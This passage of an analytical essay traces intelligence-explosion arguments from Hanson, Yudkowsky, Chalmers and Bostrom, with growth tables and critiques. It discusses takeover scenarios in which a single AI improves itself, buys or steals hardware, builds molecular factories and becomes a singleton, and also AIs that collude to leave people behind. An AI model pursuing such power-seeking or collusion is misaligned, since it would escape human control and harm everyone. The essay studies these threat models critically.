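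The precision is illusory, because two curves that both fit the past closely give doubling times for the next mode that differ by a factor of up to 160. Hanson also tried adding exponential parts together, which took four parts, including one with a 58-year doubling time that he found hard to interpret. This curve fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the other curve. But its jumps are more uneven, and they give next doubling times ranging from 0.05 years to 4 years.

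Hanson preferred the first curve, though it did worse when he tested both using data up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the next hundred years, while the simple sum predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

Hanson had even less evidence for the date. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Comparing it with the growth of brains gives 2072, and another way of counting gives dates between 2067 and 2120. His other work from 1998 widens the range. The growth paper mentions a median forecast of about 2025 for the change to a doubling time of one to two years, while an abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* puts a switch to fast growth roughly a century and a half away. The 2025 date has passed without the change, but a median forecast allows an even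 chance of a later date, so this is only mild evidence against him.

Hanson's projection rests on two transitions in the human economy, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. He included a third jump, to hunting, partly because two examples are so few, but it compares the growth of brains with the growth of output, two different things. In the March 2000 version, the mode before hunting was an even slower economy, and hunting grew only about ten times as fast. A jump of that size would make the next doubling time about seven months instead of two weeks.

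The early figures are also weak. Hanson later wrote in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor". The essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds "significant ignorance about pre-modern growth rates". Few people doubt that industry brought much faster growth than farming, but estimates of how much faster growth was under farming than under hunting depend on guesses about tiny populations.

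Roodman fitted a rival model in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets bigger, apart from random shocks, rather than moving through separate modes. The model is close to Sandberg's equation with φ at about 1.55, and its median year for infinite output is 2047. On his graph the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations". Hanson had tried a simple curve of this kind, without the shocks, and found a much worse fit, with infinite output in 2004. Roodman's model doesn't fit the recent past well, since American output per person has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Hanson's model would predict steady growth like this between jumps.

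*A note on historical economic growth* observes that both imply a dramatic acceleration this century, so the choice between them matters less for a forecast than it might seem. It accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason why modes should follow a pattern. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* is harsher, and asks how anyone can determine when a trend across economic eras applies to a new kind of event. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same complaint about analogies in 1998. The best answer would be a mechanism, and Hanson had one in machine workers. But the main example in his growth paper speeds growth up only tenfold, to a doubling time of 18 months, which is about forty times as long as the two weeks he extrapolated. The paper makes another jump plausible, but it doesn't support one that large.

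### No first machine and no winner

In Hanson's models, computers gradually become cheap enough for one job after another, so he wrote that there is "no special date" on which anyone invents machine intelligence. No machine edits itself or designs a successor. In the variant with learning, computers improve because the whole economy gains experience in making them.

Hanson assumes, rather than shows, that no project keeps the gains and no agent ends up in control. Wages and prices are competitive throughout, and he told the list that he was modelling the world economy as a whole, not "competing entities where the fastest growing one will win out". The equations contain no firms, so they cannot show whether one firm could get far ahead of the rest, a question he and Yudkowsky debated in 2008.

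In a later article for general readers, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson considered a single machine that improves itself unnoticed for a week and takes over the world. He thought such scenarios unlikely to happen soon, because an economy has so many parts that even a spectacular improvement in one usually does little for the whole. Nanotechnology, for example, would mainly make manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of American output. Human labour was different because about two-thirds of income in rich countries went directly to wages. His argument works well against a machine that has to sell its products in the ordinary economy, but it is weaker against one that can do every kind of work itself, since labour is the input he thought could transform everything.

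Hanson wrote in the same article that his own forecast did not depend on how fast machines became more intelligent, because machines with ordinary human ability were enough if they could be copied cheaply. That makes the forecast easier to believe, though it leaves out the smarter machines that Yudkowsky cared about. In Hanson's main case, even machine workers as able as human engineers do not speed up research, and computer prices follow the same path whether ten thousand or ten billion engineers work on chips. Economists later built models in which AI produces the new ideas itself.

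## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could pull ahead, 2008 to 2013

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller contributed guest posts. The dispute was over "foom", in which an AI becomes far more capable than anything around it within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky remarked that most doubters objected to the speed, while Hanson objected to the idea that it would happen in one place.

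Hanson doubted both. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. He wrote that the hardest part to believe was that an AI could improve so fast that other teams would have no time to catch up or react.

### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson opened with an imaginary business plan. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on repeated rounds of improvement, selling a few minor patents at most and keeping the main improvements for its own toolmakers. When its costs are low enough, it will expand suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often improve other tools, but such runs of improvement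 usually end quickly, and he thought that at most three in history had much changed the growth of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people think, including about how to build better computer tools. His team worked on this for years, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but it had about as good a head start as any team could have. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

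Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A company that keeps its tools to itself loses most of that help. He asked why, if nobody would believe in UberTool, anyone should believe in a small team of AIs, or a single AI, that does the same thing.

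Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead, but he thought this was because the tools did not improve the part of the work that mattered. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing consists of struggling with the typewriter, a word processor that he expected to make writers 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive, because the rest of the work happens in the brain. In addition, if a team produces only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%.

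Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive than in 1950. Yudkowsky answered that he was counting only improvements that help make further improvements. His example was an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form that runs faster. If it makes itself 20% faster and uses the extra speed to look for more optimizations, the total speedup might reach 24%, then 24.8%, but it will never get past 25%.

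The two explanations are compatible, and accepting Yudkowsky's means accepting much of Hanson's. On his account, a project can pull far ahead only if most of what drives its progress comes from inside the project. An AI company that buys its chips and electricity and takes most of its ideas from published research does not meet that condition, at least until its AI can replace those outside sources.

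### What makes a lead large or small

Hanson also asked what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, whether they are making lawnmowers or minds. He listed 15 factors. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and suggested more, including the two in the last row on the left.

| Makes a lead larger | Makes a lead smaller |
|---|---|
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Firms buy from one another, so suppliers share the gains |
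| Quality depends on a few large choices | Information leaks, and rivals copy the leader |
| The law stops firms from sharing designs | Shared standards make leaked information easier to use |
| Seizing and defending a resource costs much less than it is worth | Governments stop a few firms from winning too much |
| Designs differ greatly, and output quickly improves the producer | Rivals fill different niches and can all survive |

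Hanson called the second factor on the left "lumpy design", and it matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a project's score out of 100 depends on 100 choices worth one point each, and every project has an even chance of getting each one right. Fewer than one project in a thousand will score above 65. If the score instead depends on four choices worth 25 points each, one project in sixteen will score 100. The average is 50 in both cases, but only the second case gives a small group with a few good ideas much chance of a big lead.

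Yudkowsky thought intelligence was lumpy because a single insight, such as calculus, makes a whole range of problems easier. He expected insights into how minds work to give some AI projects a sudden advantage. Hanson replied that insights of very wide scope are rare compared with the many small ones.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply over Lenat, who had moved on from Eurisko to Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts entered by hand. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, and that researchers paid too much attention to architecture. Hanson found this plausible, and pointed out that if Lenat was right, a clever new architecture was less likely to set off a foom. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He wrote that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order,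 but you cannot explain the fact to it, even though its brain is vastly more sophisticated than Cyc.

In 2010 Hanson returned to his argument that minds, like cities, work well by getting a great many details right. The land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, by one estimate, mostly because of how people there are organised. Hanson joked about a "city-ularity", in which someone discovers a deep theory of cities, uses it to build a better one, makes trillions and perhaps takes over the world. Nobody worries about this, because cities depend on so many details.

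Later progress in AI has supported part of each view. Yudkowsky was right that entering facts by hand would not produce general intelligence. But the systems that succeeded did not come from a deep theory of how minds work either. They combine a fairly simple general design with enormous amounts of text, much of it public, which fits Hanson's view that content matters more than architecture.

### Humans and chimpanzees

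Yudkowsky used human evolution as an example of a lead that nobody else could share. Chimpanzees could not keep up with humans by trading ideas, because explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than anything it can offer in return is worth. He imagined a sceptic who insists, at a time when humans had made nothing better than hand axes, that chimpanzees will keep up. The sceptic argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. Even if they are worse at everything, the sceptic adds, both sides should gain from trade, according to the economic principle of comparative advantage.

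Hanson accepted the history but thought it supported his side. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so the innovations in human brains could spread only as humans spread. People, however, could copy an innovation from whoever had it first, which limited how far anyone got ahead. He asked what barrier would prevent such copying with AI.

Yudkowsky thought it was obvious why people could not adopt an AI's improvements. The AI would mostly improve its "brainware", and a person cannot install a better algorithm in the cortex. But this barrier exists only between AIs and people. Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the other AIs, and why the AI that made them would not trade instead of going to war.

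Humanity's lead over chimpanzees has a real weakness as a precedent for one project pulling ahead. Humans gained that lead as a whole population of rivals who copied one another, and no single human or tribe did it alone. The closest equivalent would be many AIs that trade among themselves and leave people behind. Yudkowsky considered that possibility and thought such AIs might reach a compromise, take off together and "eat the biosphere". People would be no better off, but no single machine or project would have won.

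Another of Yudkowsky's precedents, the first molecule that could copy itself, fits the idea of a single winner better. It had no similar molecules to trade with, and Yudkowsky traced all life back to it. But he wrote that it was really evolution that took over the world, since few copies of the original molecule remain. Its descendants have competed with one another ever since.

### An optimizer that works on itself

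Yudkowsky put most weight on recursion, his term for an AI improving the program that makes its improvements. Suppose an AI uses an algorithm to store and retrieve its memories, and somebody asks it to design a better one. This is an ordinary engineering problem, except that the AI can install the new algorithm in itself and use its improved memory on the next problem.

Hanson replied that many earlier innovations had also widened the range of things people could change, and that growth rates had very rarely jumped as a result. He saw no reason to reserve the word "recursive" for changes to the design of a mind. He also pointed out that being able to change everything about yourself does not give you the wisdom to do it well. Eurisko is a good example, because it could change its own rules of thumb and still stalled.

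Yudkowsky's explanation was a threshold like the Transcend Point he had described in 1998. Progress would either stall or explode unless returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a narrow range he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". He illustrated feedback with a bond that pays $10 a year. The total paid out rises in a straight line if the owner spends the interest, but exponentially if the owner uses it to buy more bonds. Reinvesting the interest changes the equation from y = f(t) to dy/dt = f(y), so growth depends on how much there already is.

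But the keyhole is wide in Sandberg's equation, X′ = gX^φ, because growth neither stops nor reaches infinity for any φ from 0 to 1. A takeoff could still be too fast for people to follow if g is large, for example because the AI thinks a million times faster than they do. That is a good reason to expect a fast takeoff, but it has little to do with recursion. Yudkowsky himself did not think that solving such equations would really describe a self-improving AI.

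Yudkowsky's best evidence against steeply diminishing returns was again evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the steps toward it did not each take ten times as long as the one before. This suggests that brains did not get much harder to improve on the way to human intelligence. It is weaker evidence about improvements beyond that level or improvements designed by engineers, and Yudkowsky listed the engineering case as a small loophole.

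### Trade, secrecy and a one-day lead

Hanson thought that people who write about the future consistently underestimate how much people depend on one another. In a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, he called this mistake a dream of autarky, or self-sufficiency. He argued that one small group could take over the world only if progress in its field depended solely on advances in that field, the group could keep producing those advances, and the advances alone were enough for a takeover. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, he wrote, but remain far behind well-connected ones.

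Yudkowsky offered the ordinary computer as a counterexample, since it does its own calculations rather than sending the hard ones to specialised processors far away. That example no longer works well, because people now send many of their hardest questions to AI systems that run on specialised chips in distant data centres.

He also described technologies that might make self-sufficiency realistic. In this scenario, factories can build almost anything from atoms, including very fast computers, and countries race to run emulations of human brains on them. One country gets emulations that can do research a day before anyone else, and they run at 10,000 times human speed. In the first hour they do more than a year's work. If they use that work to reach 100,000 times human speed, they do more than 11 years' work in the second hour, so a lead of one day could be decisive.

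Yudkowsky did not expect this to happen, but he wanted to show that races become less stable when a project has its own factories and researchers. He also granted that if emulations arrived while computers were still slow, the first ones would give nobody a special advantage.

Shulman argued that whoever first made affordable emulations would get far more research for its money than its rivals, and would do well to keep them to itself for a while. Hanson objected that a firm that uses its own emulations gives up the income it could get by renting them out, so they are not as cheap as they look. Miller added that a slower firm with good prospects could borrow the money to catch up. Shulman answered that a firm that sells the technology also loses control of the design, because intellectual property is not secure. That insecurity is a good reason to keep a design secret, but it also suggests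 that a firm will find it hard to do so.

Yudkowsky expected even less trade between AI projects. He argued that different projects had very little in common and that even ordinary AI programs hardly ever shared what they had learned, so an improvement to one would be of little use to another. Hanson expected the most successful methods to displace the many early prototypes, which would leave AIs similar enough to trade.

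Hanson also worried that talk of a single winner could be self-fulfilling. If every project believes that the others want total victory, none of them will share anything, and the result is what he called a "total tech war". Yudkowsky answered with three cases:

- If progress is smooth enough, nobody wins everything, even if nobody shares.
- If progress is steeper, one project will win everything unless they share.
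- If progress has sudden cliffs, or is naturally hard to share, one project may get the chance to take over even if they all tried to share.

Beliefs are self-fulfilling only in the middle case. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology probably belonged in that case and that AI belonged in the last case. The classification is useful, but he gave much less support for his placement of AI, and Hanson was still asking him to justify it when they moved on.

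Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. MIRI's 2013 book of the debate includes a transcript of that event and a new paper in which Yudkowsky tried to state the problem more formally.

### The multiplication factor k

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky borrowed k from Fermi's reactor, where it stood for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Adding uranium raised k, and Fermi calculated that one more layer of the same bricks, the 57th, would make the pile self-sustaining. Without the neutrons that were released late, k would have been only 0.9946, below the 1 needed to sustain the reaction. In a nuclear explosion, k might be about 2.3.

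For an AI, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky warned that minds need not behave like uranium, but he used k to distinguish three kinds of outcome. The table shows what happens to a first gain of 1 unit over repeated rounds, for three values of k. Only the value 2.3 comes from his paper, where it describes a bomb.

| k | Gain after 10 rounds | Gain after 100 rounds | Yudkowsky's name for the outcome |
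|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | Intelligence fizzle |
| 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 | Intelligence combustion |
| 2.3 | About 4,100 | More than 10³⁶ | Intelligence explosion |

In the fizzle scenario, an AI's performance rises only with the logarithm of the work it puts in. A million units of work bring a gain of 13.8 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting that gain adds almost nothing. A thousand times as much work raises the gain only to 20.7. People could build AIs as capable as von Neumann, but it would not be worth the cost, because millions of them would get little more done than one.

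The combustion scenario is roughly Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky understood it. In it, AIs at first do a small part of the world's thinking, then more as they get cheaper. Growth speeds up gradually until the economy takes between a month and a year to double. No single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress.

In the imagined intelligence explosion, one AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals much more hardware, and becomes intelligent enough to predict the structure of proteins. It orders custom proteins from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular factories. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction, but it was a specialised program and no molecular factories followed.

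The number k does not measure how long each round takes or who gets the gains. Yudkowsky paired a modest k with a whole economy and a high k with a single AI, but he acknowledged that his cases combined several questions that might have independent answers. He also asked whether "a global population of AIs" could become critical, which the definition of k allows.

His remark that Engelbart's team could use its own improvements on only a small part of the progress it relied on suggests a way to separate the two questions. Suppose each improvement leads to K further ones in the world as a whole, and a share s of those happens inside the same project. Each improvement then leads to s × K more inside the project, which can run away by itself only if s × K is more than 1. If K is 1.01, the project has to keep more than 99% of the follow-on improvements. If K is 2.3, it needs about 44%, and if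 K is 100, just over 1%.

Higher returns therefore make it easier for a project to take off without the rest of the world, as Yudkowsky believed, but they make it easier for every project. With K at 100, dozens of projects could each keep more than 1% and take off at the same time.

### Conditions for a local or global takeoff

Yudkowsky discussed where an explosion would happen in a separate part of the paper, beginning with countries. Even if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the leading country does not keep getting further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already worked out. Humans kept getting further ahead of chimpanzees because the two species did not exchange knowledge in this way.

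He then described two extremes and the conditions that would go with each.

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different for projects to trade improvements | Similar enough to trade freely |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
| Secrecy | Leading projects publish little | Few secrets, because selling an innovation pays better |
| Source of progress | One AI passes k = 1 with an algorithm that nobody else has | Each AI gets nearly all its improvements from outside |
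| Growing larger | The AI remains a single unit with one set of goals | Large AIs split into parts with their own goals |
| Followers | A rival seven days behind ends up hopelessly behind | Those behind catch up cheaply |
| Result | A singleton | Much trade and no global coordination |

Selling pays better for the same reason that Stephen King sells his novels rather than keeping them to himself. Hundreds of thousands of people buy them, and he can use the money to buy other books.

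The conditions can also occur in other combinations. For example, a few secretive companies might all build on the same published research. Their small number and secrecy would favour a local takeoff, but their designs would be so similar that one stolen file could wipe out a lead. The seven-day gap differs from the other items because it is a result of very fast growth, not a reason to expect it.

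A global takeoff could still leave people out. Yudkowsky compared them to North Koreans, with whom a foreign business could trade in principle but who would rarely be the best investment. He did see more room for partial success than in a local takeoff, where everything would depend on the leading project. If one AI in a million cared about people, it might secure a millionth of the universe for things people value, which would still be a lot.

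### When high returns produce one winner

Yudkowsky leaned toward the local extreme, which is why he wrote, "I usually use the singular rather than plural". He did so mainly because he expected returns large enough to outweigh his uncertainty about the other conditions, and to a lesser degree because he was struck by how incompatible AI designs were.

He partly conceded the second reason to Hanson. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers published their code and shared algorithms. This, along with Hanson's argument that designs would become more alike, had moved him "significantly" toward thinking the global scenario was "not completely unthinkable". The concession is small, but it concerns one of his main arguments from 2008. He also thought the two outcomes might be close enough for policy to decide between them.

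He is similarly careful in a footnote, where he explains that he writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. The term therefore covers ten thousand AIs working together in one company, but not a market of competing companies.

Yudkowsky's strongest claim was that large enough returns would produce a local explosion with one winner, almost regardless of everything else. His deliberately extreme example was a simple trick that brings superintelligence and nanotechnology five seconds after somebody finds it. The runner-up is very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds, and the finder has no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, if keeping quiet that long brings control of everything. The one exception he allowed was that very large minds might inevitably split into quarrelling parts.

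Some arithmetic supports him, up to a point. Suppose 20 projects would each find the trick at a random moment within the same two years, independently of one another. On average, the second finds it five weeks after the first. The chance that the second finds it before the first has finished depends on how long the passage to superintelligence takes:

| Length of the passage | Chance that a second project starts before the first finishes |
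|---|---|
| Five seconds | About 1 in 630,000 |
| One week | 17.5% |
| Six months | 99.7% |

The claim holds if the passage takes five seconds but not if it takes six months. Even with high returns, slow rounds of self-improvement would make the passage long enough to give rivals plenty of time to catch up.

Real projects are not independent either. If all 20 are waiting for the same new chip, or read the same published paper, they might find the trick within two days of one another instead of two years. Then even if the first project needed only a week to pull ahead, the others would find the trick before it could stop them.

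Finishing first also does not stop anyone else from finishing. If the laws of physics limit how capable a machine can get, a rival on the same path reaches that limit a little later, unless the leader prevents it. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2008 when he defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give somebody the *option* of becoming a singleton. He expected an AI with no concern for people to use that option, but thought others might not.

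His claim therefore holds only if "large enough" means that the leader can reach the top and shut out its rivals before any of them can catch up, copy it or steal its work, which makes the claim close to true by definition. Whether real returns could be that large depends on what can happen within days or months, but Yudkowsky's best evidence is the evolution of the human brain, which took millions of years.

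## How later summaries retold Good, 2010 to 2019

In the 2010s most people encountered Good's argument in someone else's summary. Chalmers presented it to academic philosophers in 2010. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute surveyed the case in a 2012 book chapter, and Barrat's *Our Final Invention* followed in 2013. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea its longest treatment. Two books for general readers came later, *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark and *Human Compatible* (2019) by the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

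### What each text kept of Good

In the extract from his book that Gizmodo published, Barrat complains that other writers almost always leave out Good's condition that the machine be docile. The table compares the six accounts from the 2010s with Vinge's 1993 essay and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper.

| Text | Words taken from Good | Docility proviso | What does the improving | Who holds power at the end |
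|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | The paragraph and a forecast | Kept | Superhuman minds that create more such minds | Not people, but no single ruler |
| Chalmers, 2010 | The paragraph as far as "ever make" | Cut | A line of machines, each designing the next | Depends on what the machines value |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | The term "intelligence explosion" | Not quoted | A large population of machines | Left open |
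| Yudkowsky, 2013 | The paragraph as far as "ever make" | Cut | Usually one AI, sometimes a population | One AI, if returns are large enough |
| Barrat, 2013 | The paragraph and the paper's opening sentence | Kept | One machine that rewrites its own program | The machine |
| Bostrom, 2014 | The paragraph | Kept | One system, at first with its builders' help | Probably a singleton |
| Tegmark, 2017 | The paragraph | Kept | Successive versions of one company's AI | In the opening story, a small team of people |
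| Russell, 2019 | The paragraph | Kept | A machine that improves its own design | Machines, unless people build them to defer |

Barrat's complaint was fair when he made it. Chalmers and Yudkowsky end their quotations of Good at "ever make", as does Loosemore (2011) in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. Later popular books restored the proviso, and even Scientific American's review of Bostrom's book, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, quotes it.

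Leaving out Good's proviso is poor evidence that a writer ignored the problem of control. Yudkowsky had worked on the problem for more than a decade. Chalmers devoted two later sections of his paper to ways of constraining the machines. He suggested, for example, giving the earliest ones a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next.

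The more important change is in the column that shows what does the improving. Writers, including critics, can quote Good's paragraph word for word and then describe a machine that rewrites itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad quotes Good as far as "left far behind" and takes the claim to be about "self-improving machines", although the words he quotes don't describe a machine improving itself.

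Muehlhauser and Salamon were the most careful on this point. They did not assume that early AIs would be in one place, and they called the "self" in "self-improvement" something of a misnomer, because an AI could also create new AIs, or several could design the next generation together. They set aside whether the result would be one dominant machine or many. Their chapter came from the organisation most closely associated with the idea of a single runaway AI, so writers there clearly did not have to frame the argument around one machine.

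In Tegmark's opening story, a secretive team inside a company builds an AI that is good at designing AIs and lets it produce one version after another. The team uses the result to make money, win over the public and finally run the world. One project keeps all the gains, but the team controls the AI throughout.

### Chalmers's line of machines

Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued in three steps:

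1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

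Chalmers supported the first step partly by pointing to evolution. It produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. The second step requires a method of making AI that people can keep improving. Programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved, but ordinary reproduction doesn't qualify, because doing it better doesn't make the children more intelligent.

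Good's argument supplies the third step, but Good claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines". Chalmers saw that this is too weak. He added the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design, so the gain never shrinks from one generation to the next.

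The next table shows how much depends on this. It follows three lines of machines that all begin with a 10% gain and lists when they reach 100 times the starting level, Chalmers's example of a multiple that might count as superintelligence.

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | Level after 50 | Generations needed for 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | 49 |
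| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.33 | 1.56 | About 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … (halving) | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never reached |

Chalmers used the halving series as an example of how the thesis might fail. In the middle row, which is more instructive, every machine designs a better one, as Good said, and there is no ceiling on how intelligent they can get. But at one generation a second, reaching 100 times the starting level would take about 140 times the present age of the universe.

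Chalmers pointed out that, despite the word "always", the thesis only has to hold for one type of system and a limited number of generations. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase, and at seven months each they would fit within thirty years. So an opponent can't refute him just by observing that nothing grows forever.

He also showed that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It needs some ability, plausibly programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and somebody or something has to use it. That ability must also go along with others that people care about, such as doing science, since an explosion in programming skill might bring little wisdom or happiness with it. Chalmers treated each of these conditions as an open question.

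Chalmers gives thin evidence for the proportionality thesis. He wrote that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad makes two good objections. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains hold up over many rounds. It also treats design ability as if it were intelligence, and plenty of people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. One could add that Turing did not make the computer alone. Crediting him with the work of a research community is the same simplification that turns Good's argument into a story about one machine.

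Chalmers admitted that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. Even if returns did diminish, he argued, a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the same effects. He thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation, since people or machines might choose not to build the next generation.

An optimist about the explosion might reply that it takes only one AI+ strongly motivated to create a successor. Chalmers thought this might well be right if that machine was the first AI+, but if others already existed, they might be able to stop it. The sequence of machines in his argument can therefore occur in a world with many other machines, and being first matters only in some cases.

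### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom began his book with Hanson's growth modes, including the projected one in which the economy doubles every two weeks, but he based none of his argument on them. He thought there were stronger reasons to expect a revolution in machine intelligence than curves fitted to economic history. The economy-wide account takes up a few opening pages, and the rest of the book is mostly about a "system".

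The takeoff begins when that system matches an ordinary adult who has access to today's information and tools. Later it matches all of humanity put together, and the takeoff ends when it is vastly more intelligent than that. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. To explain why, he used a ratio:

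Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to make the system one unit more intelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, the guide for an online reading group that worked through the book in 2014, notes that the equation is true by definition. Bostrom's argument depends on how he expected the two quantities to change.

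He thought recalcitrance was high for most ways of raising intelligence without machines. Better diet has already produced most of the gains it can. People put enormous effort into improving organisations, yet the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. For AI, he thought recalcitrance could be low near the human level. Researchers might be missing just one key insight. A machine that could suddenly read with understanding could absorb the contents of a great library. A project could also buy far more hardware as soon as it was worth buying.

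In the discussion under the guide, one participant asked why an AI would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. It was a good question, because large language models learned from vast amounts of public text, on huge numbers of chips, while they were still much worse than people at most things. Bostrom's last two reasons are strongest if a human-level machine arrives all at once, with easy improvements still to be made, but developers have been making those improvements along the way. His remaining reason is a missing insight, which is possible in any field, but he gave no particular grounds for expecting one in AI.

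He had a better case that optimization power would rise. Success attracts money and researchers, and eventually the system reaches the "crossover", his term for the point where its own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. The guide uses Google in 2014 to show how far off this can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save 0.05% of its time. Its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. To get near the crossover, Google would have to supply most of what its employees depend on.

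Bostrom also worked out an example with numbers. Suppose a roughly constant human effort has been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last for the same effort, so the effort needed per unit must have been falling in proportion to 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. Now let the system contribute effort in proportion to its intelligence, and set I = 1 at the crossover, where it contributes as much as the people do. The equation becomes:

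dI/dt = c × (1 + I) × I

In the equation, the 1 stands for the people's effort, the I beside it for the system's own effort, and the last I for the effect of falling recalcitrance. The constant c is 0.0385 a month, which matches the old doubling time of 18 months. Under this equation, the system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

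The result in this example depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall. In the table, only that assumption changes, and the rest of the example stays the same, including the speed of growth at the crossover.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold | Eventual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months | Infinity at 18 months |
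| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | Doubles every 18 months |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years | A straight line |

The times to the first doubling differ by no more than a factor of about two, but the times to a thousandfold gain range from a year and a half to two thousand years. Someone watching a system just after the crossover would struggle to tell which of these futures had begun.

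### Thorstad's objections to the growth

Bostrom's example bases its historical trend on Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad objects that Bostrom misread this history in two ways. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteen-fold increase in research effort, so effort was not constant. Intelligence also did not double along with the hardware.

The correction about effort matters less than Thorstad believes. He measures the effort each *doubling* takes, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort each *unit* takes. Capacity doubled every two years, so it rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years. Even though the effort per doubling rose eighteen-fold, the effort per unit fell by a factor of about 165,000. If an AI's research effort grew in step with its capacity, Sandberg's exponent φ would be about 1.8, and capacity in the equation would still reach infinity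 on a definite date.

The correction about intelligence is much more damaging. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues showing that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. If intelligence behaves like this, the feedback in Bostrom's example is far weaker than he assumed.

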